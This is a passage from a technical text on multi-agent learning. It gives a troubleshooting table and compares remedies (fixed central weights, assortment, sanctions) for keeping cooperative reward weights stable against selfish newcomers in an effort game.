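| A fitness-only newcomer earns more than the agent it replaced | The two aims conflict | Use one of the three remedies below |
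| The newcomer beats its partner but earns less than the agent it replaced | Its advantage is only relative | Stop copying weights within pairs |
| A newcomer with the tuned weights gains just as much | Roles changed during retraining | Compare agents in the same role |
| The total is low, but cooperative agents earn more than selfish ones | Poor learning | Train longer, or add agents gradually |
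| Scores drop with strangers and recover when learning resumes | Too little variety in training | Train with more kinds of partner |
| Cooperation stops when all payoffs are multiplied | Some features have a fixed size | Scale those features with the payoffs |

If the aims do conflict, the simplest remedy is to set everyone's weights centrally and prevent changes. In the effort game, this keeps each agent's fitness at 1. It suits a designer who owns all the agents, but with several owners it requires a contract and a way to check compliance. Weights are not visible from outside, and inferring them requires watching each agent in more than one group. Someone also has to retune the weights whenever the game changes.

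Another option is to make agents with the same weights meet more often. In the effort game with an assortment of 0.6, agents with λ = 1 get 1 and a fitness-only newcomer among them averages 0.95, so the population passes the basic invasion test. But a newcomer with λ = 0.6 averages 1.04 and would spread. Only complete assortment protects λ = 1 against every such newcomer. Sorting agents also requires a reliable measure of their weights or behaviour, and it prevents some useful partnerships between different kinds of agent.

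Sanctions reduce the reward for selfish behaviour without changing the weights. In the effort game, a fine of more than 0.25 for any effort below 1 removes the newcomer's gain. If the fine works, agents rarely incur it once they have learned, but someone has to measure effort accurately and collect the fines. When the agents do the punishing themselves, each fine can greatly reduce the group's reward, as in Harvest. Willis and colleagues also note that selfish agents may punish cooperators to hold them back. An agent that cooperates but never punishes avoids the loss of reward that comes with punishing, so a designer who relies on sanctions should repeat the invasion test with a newcomer of that kind.
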